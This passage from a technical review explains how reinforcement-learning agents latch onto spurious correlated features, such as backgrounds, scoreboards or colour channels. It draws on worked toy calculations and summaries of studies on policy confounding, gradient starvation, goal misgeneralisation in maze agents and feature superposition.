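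Researchers had observed similar correlations before this theory existed. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog and tested them on 11 others. The reward measured how far the character moved to the right. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the agent highlighted the timer, the scoreboard and background objects such as clouds, all of which change as the character advances.

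An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. When Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard during training, mean test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. This is better evidence than the maps because it shows that removing the feature changed performance. The gain was modest, and test reward remained far below 5,000.

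Song and colleagues call it *observational overfitting* when an agent fits properties of its observations that are irrelevant to how the environment works. In their model, the observation of state s in level θ is h(f(s), g_θ(s)). The function f produces features that are the same in every level, such as the character and its enemies, g_θ produces features specific to the level, and h combines them. In a linear control task with one training level, a policy can put any share α of its weight on the general features and 1 − α on the level-specific ones and still be optimal. This is the same ambiguity as the split between w_o and w_b at ρ = 1. For a one-step version of the task, they proved that gradient descent from random starting weights cannot remove the level-specific part, so performance has to drop on new levels.

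Suau and colleagues later interpreted the Sonic result as policy confounding. This interpretation fits the timer well, because the timer indicates the character's position only as long as the agent moves through the level at the same pace. It fits the clouds less well because they scroll as the character moves, so much of their correlation with its position comes from the game itself. Testing on new levels changes both correlations at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

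*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) identifies another reason for agents to learn level-specific features. It compares two levels of the game Ninja that begin with equivalent scenes but different backgrounds. The agent should move right in both, but it needs 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. Discounting makes the shorter level worth more at the start, so an accurate value estimate has to distinguish the levels, and the critic can use the background to do so. If the actor and critic share an encoder, training the critic can add information about the background to the features the actor uses. The advantage depends less on the number of remaining steps, so Raileanu and Fergus trained the policy network to predict the advantage and used a separate network to predict the value.

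Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens to the codes after such a separation. In PPO agents trained on a set of procedurally generated games, the actor's code contained 20% less information about which level the agent was in than a shared code did, and the critic's contained 35% more. They also proved an upper limit on the difference between the return on training levels and on all levels:

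gap ≤ √(2D² I(Z_A; L) / |L|),

where I(Z_A; L) is the information in the actor's code about the level, |L| is the number of training levels, and D depends on the largest possible return. An actor whose code contains no information about the level therefore has no such gap. A code with a lot of this information may still generalise, since the formula gives only an upper limit.

### Tests for each source of correlation

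Measuring a correlation under a different policy can show where it comes from. In the object and background example, an agent that acts at random still sees matching features in 95% of images, so the correlation comes from the environment. In the Frozen T-Maze, random movement largely removes the correlation between location and signal, so the policy must have created it. In Key2Door, the correlation comes from both the environment and the policy. Even an agent that chooses left and right with equal probability has the key on 83.2% of its visits to cell 6, because the designer placed the start next to the key.

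A test for reliance on a correlation built into the environment has to change the pairing itself, for example by reversing which background goes with which object. If the policy created the correlation, the test can keep the task the same and put the agent in situations it usually avoids. Suau and colleagues call success in such cases *out-of-trajectory* generalisation. They imagine an office robot that fetches coffee through a corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy instead. It knows both places and both errands, but it has learned to infer the errand from where it is.

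In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) tested agents without changing the environment. Each agent took over a simulated robot partway through a successful run by another, independently trained agent. With a humanoid robot, PPO agents failed 3.9% of the time when continuing their own runs and 81.6% of the time when continuing those of other PPO agents. For a four-legged robot, which is easier to balance, the figures were 1.0% and 3.5%. Restarting agents from states they had visited earlier in training cut the failure rate of another algorithm, soft actor-critic, to less than a third in most settings.

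The relay test shows how narrow an agent's experience can be, but failing it does not prove that an agent relies on a spurious feature. Lan and colleagues found that each agent kept its balance with its own posture and that different agents visited states that hardly overlapped. An agent taking over may therefore meet a posture it has never learned to control, which is closer to diversity shift than to correlation shift. Swapping one feature while keeping the rest of the input fixed, as in the test with the opposite signal, gives more direct evidence that an agent relies on that feature.

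Racing drones show a similar problem. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, added a gate to a track that a drone's policy had mastered. The gate lay on the drone's usual path, so the drone did not need to fly differently, but it crashed after passing through. A policy trained on another track turned the wrong way at the first gate of a new track, in the direction its training track had required. Green and colleagues conclude that policies trained on a single track memorise one sequence of observations and actions. But the added gate changed the drone's observations in a way that training never had, so the crash does not show which feature the policy had relied on.

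## How training divides credit between features that occur together

Gradient updates set the weight on each feature, whether the environment or the agent's own behaviour makes the features occur together. If both features predict the reward, the division of credit depends largely on how fast each weight grows. The simple policy from the earlier sections, with log-odds w_o·o + w_b·b for A's action, is small enough that we can calculate this division exactly. As before, the numbers come from calculation, not from trained agents.

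### How fast each weight grows

With σ′(x) for the derivative σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), the gradients of the expected return J = ρσ(w_o + w_b) + (1 − ρ)σ(w_o − w_b) are

∂J/∂w_o = ρσ′(w_o + w_b) + (1 − ρ)σ′(w_o − w_b) and

∂J/∂w_b = ρσ′(w_o + w_b) − (1 − ρ)σ′(w_o − w_b).

Every image pushes the object's weight up, while the background's weight goes up on matched images and down on mismatched ones. Both weights start at zero, where σ′(0) = 0.25. At ρ = 0.95, the initial gradient is therefore 0.25 for the object and 0.225 for the background. The object is always right and the background is wrong on one image in twenty, yet the background starts with 90% of the object's gradient.

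If training follows these gradients in small steps until the policy takes the right action on 98.2% of matched images, the weights are about 2.4 for the object and 1.6 for the background. The policy then takes the right action 69% of the time on mismatched images.

This assumes that the two features reach the policy equally strongly, which is unlikely in a real network. Suppose the background arrives as k·b instead of b, so that its influence on the log-odds is k·w_b. The gradient for w_b is then k times larger, and each unit of weight has k times the effect, so the influence initially grows at a rate of 0.225k². This exceeds the object's rate of 0.25 once k² is greater than 1.11, so a background signal about 5% stronger than the object's is enough to make the background's influence grow faster at first.

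The factor k is a simple stand-in for *salience*, which is how fast a network learns to use a feature compared with another that predicts reward equally well. At k = 2, by the time the policy is right on 98.2% of matched images, the background's influence is about 3 and the object's is about 1. The policy's return is 0.94, even though its accuracy on mismatched images has fallen from 50% before training to 11%. With further training, that accuracy falls to about 9% and then recovers, because mismatched images eventually supply most of the remaining gradient. Getting back to 50% takes roughly ten times as many steps as the first phase.

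### Learning from rare successes

Reward is worse than labels at correcting a policy that already relies on the background. Let z be the log-odds of the right action on an image, so that the agent takes that action with probability σ(z). The gradient of cross-entropy, the standard loss for labelled images, is that of −log σ(z), and it pushes z up by 1 − σ(z). The gradient of expected reward pushes z up by σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The extra factor σ(z) makes this push weak when the background favours a wrong action, because the agent then rarely tries the right one.

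On a mismatched image where z is −4, the gradient is 0.98 for cross-entropy and 0.018 for expected reward. The expected-reward gradient is much smaller because the agent tries the right action on fewer than one in fifty of these images.

The difference can even reverse the direction of an update. The table shows the average updates over all training images for a policy with weights (0, 4), which follows the background, at ρ = 0.95:

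| Training signal | Change in object weight | Change in background weight |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | +0.018 | +0.016 |
| Cross-entropy | +0.066 | −0.032 |

With labels, the 5% of images that are mismatched affect training more than the 95% that the policy already gets right, so the weight on the background falls. With expected reward, matched and mismatched images contribute in proportion to their frequency, and the background's weight keeps growing. The object's weight grows slightly faster, so the policy still improves on mismatched images, but it needs 12.6 times as many steps as with labels to get them right half the time. If z starts at −8, it needs 333 times as many.

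Research on policy gradients supports this account. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyses policies that store a separate number for each action in each state and turn these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which generalises σ to more than two actions. The gradient for an action is proportional to the product of how often the agent visits the state, the action's current probability and its advantage, so even an excellent action gets a tiny update if its probability is tiny.

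In one published example, three actions earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 gets close to the best action within 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to leave it. Both of the top two actions have a positive advantage at the start, but the second-best one grows faster because it has five times the probability of the best. Once it dominates, the best action has an advantage of only about 0.1. The updates used exact gradients, so sampling noise did not cause the delay.

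Mei and colleagues also proved that the method always reaches the best policy eventually, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. The guarantee depends on the lowest probability that the best action has during training. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes longer tasks in which the delay is exponential or worse. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) calls the mechanism self-trapping and proposes giving more weight to actions that were both better than average and surprising.

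*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) showed that training with cross-entropy, which uses log-probabilities, must converge slowly, whereas training on an expected value must be sensitive to the starting weights. This sensitivity matters more here, because early training may leave the policy relying on the background when later training begins.

An entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions, helps in theory. A bonus of strength τ changes the gradient on an image to (1 − τz)σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and Mei and colleagues proved that the error then shrinks exponentially in t. In the object and background example, the best policy with the bonus has log-odds of 1/τ for the right action on every image, which requires a weight of zero on the background. But at z = −4, a bonus of τ = 0.01 raises the gradient by only 4%, so it hardly speeds up the escape.

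### When progress on common images undoes progress on rare ones

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that have to learn several things with shared weights. Its smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different action rewarded in each situation. The policy has one weight for each situation and a third that favours the same action in both, so raising the third weight helps in one situation and hurts in the other. The cosine of the angle between the two situations' gradients is −½, so learning about one situation partly undoes learning about the other.

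Slow learning from rare successes makes this worse. The agent gets more reward and larger updates from the situation it already handles better, so it improves there first, while its performance in the other may fall. Once it has learned the first situation, the gradient from that situation disappears, and the agent has to learn the second from very few successes. Schaul and colleagues found that 20% of their runs hit a plateau of this kind when they started from low performance. The plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own network, and also when the agent learned from uniformly random actions or from labels.

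Their theory is about situations, not features, but matched and mismatched images can take the place of the two situations. The gradients for the two kinds of image then point in the directions (1, k) and (1, −k), and the cosine of the angle between them is

(1 − k²)/(1 + k²).

At k = 1 this value is zero, so learning from matched images does not change the policy's behaviour on mismatched ones. At k = 2 it is −0.6, which explains why success on mismatched images fell from 50% to 9% in the earlier calculation. In this model, a correlation between features harms performance on the rare, mismatched images only when the spurious feature is also the more salient one.

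The experiments in *Ray Interference* used small problems without a sequence of states. Schaul and colleagues suspect that the same process causes some of the plateaus in video games, but note that plateaus "are not omnipresent in deep RL". Random actions and older data should help here, as they often did against policy confounding.

### Gradient starvation

The gradients from labels and reward also shrink because both contain the factor 1 − σ(z), which approaches zero as the policy becomes more likely to choose correctly. Once one feature is enough to get an image right, that image provides little gradient for learning any other feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* after finding that the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones.

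If ρ = 1 and the background is twice as salient as the object, the background's influence grows four times as fast as the object's throughout training. When the two influences add up to 4, the gradient on each image has fallen from 0.25 to 0.018, and the object's influence is still only 0.8. Training slows down because the background has already made the policy successful, not because the object is hard to learn.

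Adding layers can widen the gap. Suppose each feature passes through one encoder weight and one policy weight, which start out equal. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so a feature's influence grows in proportion to its current size. If both features' influences start at 0.01 and the background is again twice as salient, the background has 95% of the total influence when the two add up to 4, compared with 80% in the single-layer policy.

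Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formally analyze how networks trained on labels divide credit between features. They approximate the network as linear in its weights, which is accurate for extremely wide networks, and define a feature as a direction in which the network's output can change. One feature starves another if increasing the first feature's strength lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. They prove that this happens when the first feature is stronger and the two are slightly coupled, meaning that the same examples contain some of both.

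The proof covers problems with two classes and two features, trained using cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights. It does not cover policy gradients, although the factor that causes the effect appears there too. The features in the proof are mathematical directions and need not correspond to anything a person would name, such as an object or a background.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated this effect by training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points. When they shifted the groups slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

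They then tested the theory on a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. A network trained to recognise blond hair was right on 94.6% of all test images but only 40.4% of those in its worst group. Replacing the penalty on the network's weights with a penalty on the size of its outputs, which keeps any one feature from making the network too confident, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%. This supports the theory because the change targets the mechanism the theory proposes and uses no labels for the spurious feature.

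A second test used handwritten digits in two colours, with colour matching the label in 80% or 90% of the training images. In the test images the match fell to 10%, and ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy, compared with 68.4% with the new penalty. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a rule based on a digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time in training. Colour was the better predictor there, and a network might well rely on it even without starvation. The researchers also used the test condition to choose their settings.

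### Agents that learned to seek coloured shapes

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the largest test of these ideas in reward-trained agents. Its agents saw images of small mazes, each containing a goal object such as a red cross. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave −0.1. The agents learned with PPO for 3 million steps, using a convolutional network with 4.8 million weights. The goal always had the same colour and shape, so these two features were perfectly correlated. In mazes without a second object, an agent could earn full reward by going to any object it saw.

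Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in sequence. The study began with 108 such agents and added 190 that also saw a distractor, an object with no effect on the reward, for a total of 298. The tests introduced one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to seek, and placed two objects in each maze. This gave 276 pairs of objects, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

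Training did not prepare the agents to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices might have been erratic. Brown and Young checked this by giving each object a score for each agent, much as chess ratings summarise the results of games. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object it would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This shows that the agents' preferences were consistent, but not how well their training history predicts those preferences.

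Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did. The cross was the strongest feature. Black was the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage after the second. An agent that learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and inhibited learning about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, but crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the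 final preferences considerably.

Brown and Young relate the inhibition to gradient starvation. An agent that already goes for red objects does well as soon as it meets a red cross, so training does little to teach it about the cross shape. Deep networks can also lose some of their ability to learn over long training, which might contribute, but this alone would not explain why the inhibition depends on the goals sharing a feature.

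### A formula for dividing the credit

To predict preferences from training history, Brown and Young built a small model of how an agent comes to value features. Let φ be a list of zeros and ones that marks the features of an object, so that a red cross has ones for red and cross. The model gives an object the value

v = φ · Sw,

where w is a list of ten numbers that change during training and S is a fixed matrix of saliences. If only one object is in the maze, the model's probability of reaching it is σ(v).

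The model is trained in simulation to raise the probability of reaching the goal, with an entropy bonus of strength τ. Three factors make up its gradient with respect to w. The objective changes with the probability at a rate of 1 − τv, the probability changes with the value at a rate of σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), and the value changes with w in the direction Sᵀφ. The gradient is therefore

(1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ.

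The first three factors are single numbers, so every update moves w along the same line, in the direction Sᵀφ. Training stops when τv = 1, which means that the goal has reached a value of 1/τ. Starting from w₀, the final w is

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The formula projects w₀ to the nearest w that gives the goal a value of 1/τ.

If two features have saliences of 2 and 1 and w starts at zero, Sᵀφ is (2, 1) and its squared length is 5. The final w is (2/5, 1/5) divided by τ. Multiplying by the saliences again gives each feature's value, which is 4/5 of the total for the first and 1/5 for the second. The background and the object received the same shares under gradient starvation at k = 2, because salience enters the calculation twice in both cases.

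The formula also reproduces the effects of a second stage. Suppose that all features are equally salient and that 1/τ is 1. After training on a red diamond, red and diamond are worth 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, and training adds the missing 0.5 in equal parts to red and cross:

| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
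| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the diamond keeps its value, red becomes stronger, and the cross gets half of what it would have received alone. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, the red cross would have started at zero and the order of the stages would not have mattered. This matches the behavior of the agents, which showed no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

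Fitting the model to all the agents gave squared saliences of 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. If the starting values are ignored, the formula assigns about two thirds of a red cross's value to its shape, but slightly more than half of a red diamond's value to its colour. Both results match the preferences of the agents trained on these goals.

Overall, the model predicted the more frequently reached object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% excluding episodes that ended without reaching either object. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with a single training stage, it still predicted the behavior of two-stage agents much better than a version that used only the last stage.

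### Whether agents valued combinations of features

In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. An agent could instead learn the combination, so that a red cross is worth more than the sum of the values of red and cross. Brown and Young compared several models to examine this. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed choices, so lower is better. The last column excludes episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

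| Model | Fitted numbers | Loss | Loss for choices between objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix S | 57 | 0.151 | 0.075 |
| Full matrix S, order of stages ignored | 57 | 0.153 | 0.078 |
| Pairs of features added, no effects across features | 67 | 0.161 | 0.086 |
| No effects across features | 12 | 0.177 | 0.082 |
| Last stage only | 57 | 0.204 | 0.106 |
| Equal probabilities | 0 | 0.368 | 0.142 |

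The model with pairs of features did worse than the full model, but Brown and Young had also removed the entries of S that let training on one feature change the value of another, to keep the number of fitted values low. The result is therefore not good evidence against combinations. The simpler model also lacks these entries, so it is the fair comparison, and adding pairs to it lowered the loss from 0.177 to 0.161. For choices between the two objects, however, the loss rose slightly from 0.082 to 0.086, so pairs seem to help mainly in predicting whether an agent reaches any object at all.

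Two further fits ignored the training history and set values directly from each agent's choices. The loss was 0.125 with one value for each feature and 0.092 with one for each whole object. Compared with assigning equal probabilities, the feature fit reduced the loss by about 88% as much as the object fit did. The remaining difference may reflect learned combinations of features, but the object fit also used 7,152 values instead of 2,980, so it could fit more of the noise.

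Neither result reveals how the network encodes colour and shape, because the study measured choices, not the activity of units.

The study is also limited to one algorithm, one network architecture and one kind of maze, with a single random seed for each agent. Brown and Young argue that having many agents with similar training histories partly makes up for the lack of additional seeds. This is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but less so for individual examples such as the agent trained on a red diamond.

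### Colour channels and random seeds

Agents in an earlier maze experiment seemed to show the opposite preference. After being trained to reach a yellow line, they chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the experiment. They first noticed that shrinking the original images had made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about 20% of the time. For their own version, they redrew the objects in pure colours and kept both shapes visible at all times.

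In one experiment, researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line and others the gem. All the agents had earned their reward in the same task, and most could still navigate well.

The apparent preference for shape came largely from colour. A camera image stores separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow consists of red and green, so an agent can recognise a yellow line by its red channel, its green channel or both. A green line resembles the training goal to an agent that relies on the green channel, even though a person would say the colour has changed.

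Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation with mazes on a black background. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly between them, and many had no strong preference. Agents' preferences between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But one agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

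The two channels are like an object and a background at ρ = 1, with nearly equal salience. A single-layer policy would give them similar weights, because any small initial difference would become negligible as both weights grew. In the two-layer calculation above, starting influences of 0.02 and 0.01 grow by the same factor, so the first feature still has two thirds of the total at the end. Random starting weights can therefore have a lasting effect on which feature a deep network uses, which may partly explain why the agents differed.

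The results of the two maze studies are compatible if salience depends on the particular feature and the image it appears in. In Brown and Young's mazes, red was less salient than the cross but more salient than the diamond. Neither study supports a general rule that agents prefer shape or colour.

Such studies can also miss rare preferences if they use too few seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

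## How two features come to share neurons

A policy that relies on both the object and the background can still read them from separate units. The two features share neurons only if training makes the same units respond to both. Their codes merge only if the encoder also discards the information that distinguishes them.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for shared neurons: the code is too small for all the features, images with the same correct output gradually come to have the same code, or neurons fire mainly for one class and so pick up background features. Most of the evidence comes from supervised learning or from small networks that learn to reproduce their input. As before, the numbers for the object and background are calculated.

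### A code with room for one direction

At ρ = 0.95, o and b each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Their sum and difference, scaled to unit length, have very different variances:

Var((o + b)/√2) = (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/2 = 1.9 and

Var((o − b)/√2) = (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9)/2 = 0.1.

The shared direction has 19 times the variance of the difference. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for compressing data, keeps the directions with the most variance. If it can keep only one, it keeps o + b, the merged code.

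A network that has to reproduce both features from a single unit would do the same. The table gives the average squared error of the best linear reconstruction from three possible units:

| What the unit encodes | Error for the object | Error for the background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o + b | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| o | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| b | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

This argument assumes that the network must reproduce both features. Reward in the example depends only on the object, so an agent with a single unit that encodes o can earn 1, whereas an agent with the merged code can earn at most 0.975. A small code alone therefore doesn't make merging the best solution for a reward-trained agent.

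Training may still pass through a nearly merged code before reaching that solution. Suppose the encoder's only unit computes u·o + v·b, and all weights start close to zero. The initial gradients for the object and the background are 0.25 and 0.225, as calculated earlier, so u and v grow in roughly that proportion. The unit's response is then proportional to 0.475 on matched images and 0.025 on mismatched ones, again a ratio of 19. By the time the policy is right on 98.2% of matched images, the unit's response to mismatched images is still only about 14% as strong, and the policy is right on about 63% of them. Further training slowly increases u relative to v.

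"Room" also depends on more than the number of units. A single unit that computes 2o + b takes the values 3, 1, −1 and −3 on the four images, so a nonlinear policy could recover both features from it. Having too few units forces a loss of information only if the layers after the encoder are too simple to separate such values, or if noise blurs them.

### Correlated features in small autoencoders

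*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studied small networks that had more features to represent than dimensions. The networks were autoencoders, which compress their input into a short code and then reconstruct it. Each input feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The networks often stored more features than the code had dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*. An active feature then slightly activates others that overlap with it, but this interference is rare if features are rarely active together. The output layer can remove some of it with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

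The experiments on correlation used pairs of features that were active at the same time. With two pairs and two dimensions, the network gave the two features in each pair orthogonal directions, so they did not interfere with each other. A larger network with two sets of ten correlated features and ten dimensions did the same within each set. With three pairs and only two dimensions, the network placed the features of each pair side by side.

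When the network had even less room, it collapsed pairs of features into a merged code, representing two features x and y by their principal component, (x + y)/√2, and dropping (x − y)/√2. Whether this happened depended on how often the features were active. In the experiment with three pairs, no pair collapsed when the features were active up to about 5% of the time, and all three had collapsed at 25% to 50%. At higher rates, the solution became equivalent to PCA.

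The object and background are at the dense end of this range because every image contains both. Correlated features in these autoencoders were active together but had independent values, whereas in the example the values themselves have a correlation of 0.9, so dropping the difference loses even less information.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, examined correlated values more closely. In an autoencoder that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, the reconstruction of feature i is

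f̂ᵢ = σ(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ + cᵢ),

where wᵢ is the feature's direction in the code, ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ measures its overlap with another direction, cᵢ is a constant and σ is here the output function, such as a ReLU. The sum is the interference from other features. If they are correlated with feature i, the interference can help the reconstruction. For a linear autoencoder with a merged code, the formula gives ½o + ½b as the estimate of the object. The background supplies half of the right answer on matched images and cancels the object on mismatched ones. Prieto and colleagues likewise note that the interference becomes less useful when correlations at test time differ from those in training.

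In one of their experiments, autoencoders compressed 12 features whose correlations formed a ring. With a code of fewer than six dimensions, even the autoencoder with a ReLU arranged the features much as PCA would. With six to ten dimensions it placed them in opposing pairs, and with 12 it gave each its own direction. Autoencoders for 10,000 common words also placed related words together when the code had 200 dimensions. This clustering weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

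Weight decay can therefore merge features in a network that has room for both. Suppose a linear autoencoder for o and b has two units, and training adds λ times the sum of its squared weights to the loss. If p is the share of a direction that the network reproduces and v is the variance in that direction, the loss from that direction is

v(1 − p)² + λp,

which is lowest at p = 1 − λ/(2v), or at zero if this is negative. The network drops o − b once λ reaches 0.2 but keeps o + b until λ reaches 3.8. Between these values, it has a merged code and a spare dimension.

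### Mixed neurons without a shortage of room

A neuron that responds to both features is limited evidence that they have merged, because neurons in a mixed code also respond to both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a mixed code made by rotating a separate code by 45 degrees. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites earlier work showing that noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can also produce neurons with mixed responses.

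Correlation does not necessarily favour mixed neurons either. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when the most efficient code gives each feature its own neurons. Their theorem covers linear autoencoders with more neurons than features and no negative activity, which must reproduce every feature while keeping activity and weights small. Separate neurons are best if the data contain every combination of the features' extreme values, even if some combinations are rare.

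The object and background are an example. A neuron that computes o − b would have a value of −2 on images of B on green, so it needs a constant of 2 to avoid negative activity. At ρ = 0.95, its average squared activity is then 4.2, while two separate neurons that compute o + 1 and 1 − b have a total of 4. The separate code has the slightly lower total because a few images show B on green. At ρ = 1, there are no such images and o − b is always zero, so the mixed neuron needs no constant and has no activity.

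Dorrell and colleagues found a similar pattern in nonlinear networks. One network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and where it was within that region. Removing extreme combinations of the two answers from the training data made neurons much more mixed than correlating the answers while keeping every combination. But this network had to report both features. An agent rewarded only for the object does not, so the efficiency argument does not predict whether it will encode the background.

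### A test of limited capacity with reward

In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested limited capacity in agents trained on reward. In their simplest task, the agent first chooses branch S or branch E, then sees the values of two of three features and has to reproduce them. The reward is a fixed amount for the branch minus the squared errors. On branch S, the agent sees features 1 and 3 or features 2 and 3. On branch E, it sees features 1 and 3 or features 1 and 2.

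If the code has two dimensions and the agent always chooses S, the best code puts features 1 and 2 in the same direction, because they never appear together on S. When the agent tries E, these features interfere. Suppose the fixed reward is 0 for S and 0.5 for E. With the code fitted to S, the agent earns 0 on S and −0.5 on E, so it keeps choosing S. It could earn 0.5 on E with a code of the same size fitted to E.

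Shi and colleagues then trained neural networks on this task with PPO. When the code had two dimensions, all 100 agents that started with a high probability of choosing E ended up preferring it, compared with only 4 of 100 that started with a low probability. With 64 dimensions, every agent ended up preferring E.

These results show that limited capacity can affect the codes and choices of reward-trained agents, and that an agent's own behaviour can determine which features share a direction. The features that shared a direction rarely occurred together, so the results do not show that features merge because they co-occur. The reward depended on both visible features, and their values were independent, so giving them the same direction would have reduced the reward. The object and background have nearly identical values, so they can share a direction with little loss of reward. Testing whether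 reward-trained agents merge such features would require a task where their values are correlated, and there appears to be no published test of this kind that varies the size of the code.

The agents' codes were only one cause of low returns. In a longer version of the task with four stages, agents with a two-dimensional code usually saw only the early stages. Letting them temporarily start from any stage improved their final return in all 20 comparisons, even when Shi and colleagues froze the encoder. The agents had evidently not learned to use their code fully. Similar changes helped in several public benchmarks, but Shi and colleagues do not claim that superposition caused the poor performance there.

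### Images that need the same output

Features can also disappear from a code because the network gives similar codes to images with the same correct output. van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, modelled this for two training inputs x₁ and x₂ with targets y₁ and y₂. An encoder maps each input to a code h, and a decoder maps the code to an output. If the codes start close together, both maps are roughly linear in the region between them. For a network with small starting weights, the codes end at a distance given by

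‖h₁ − h₂‖² = √(τ_y/τ_h) ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ‖y₁ − y₂‖,

where τ_y and τ_h are larger the more slowly the decoder and encoder learn. If the targets are the same, the distance is zero and the two codes merge.

Suppose the network already gives the right output for one of two inputs with the same target. It can correct its output for the other input by changing the decoder or by moving that input's code towards the first input's code. Gradient descent does some of both, so the codes move closer together. If the starting weights are large, the codes begin far apart and the decoder can fit each one separately. The final distance between the codes then depends mostly on the random starting weights.

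van Rossem and Saxe tested the theory on a task with two binary inputs, in which the correct output depends on whether the inputs are equal. A 20-layer network with small starting weights merged the inputs that had the same target, and one with large weights did not. A two-layer network merged only one of the two pairs, contrary to the theory, which assumes a very flexible network. In another task, a network had to report either the horizontal or the vertical position of a blob, depending on a signal. With small starting weights, its code lost the position that was irrelevant under each signal.

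These networks merged inputs, which is different from merging features. In the object and background example, merging the two images of A and the two images of B gives a code that contains only the object, which is what the task requires. The theory implies a worse result at ρ = 1, where the only two training images, A on green and B on blue, differ in both features. In the linear approximation, training changes the encoder's response only along the difference between these images, so the object and background change the code together. A mismatched image would fall between the two training codes.

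The equations for two inputs have the same form as those of a two-layer linear network, which has no activation function. Van Rossem and Saxe cite Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's exact solutions for deep linear networks with particular starting weights. In the simplest case, a two-layer linear network learns to reproduce both o and b, and the share p of each direction that it reproduces grows at a rate proportional to v·p(1 − p). The difference o − b therefore takes 19 times as long to learn as o + b. A network with ample capacity can have an almost merged code for much of training, but it eventually loses this code unless training stops early or weight decay suppresses the difference.

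### What counts as the same output for an agent

The closest equivalent of a target is the best action for a policy and the value of each action for a value function. Two images can have the same best action but different action values, as in the two levels of Ninja described earlier. Training a policy would push the codes for such images together, while training a value function would push them apart.

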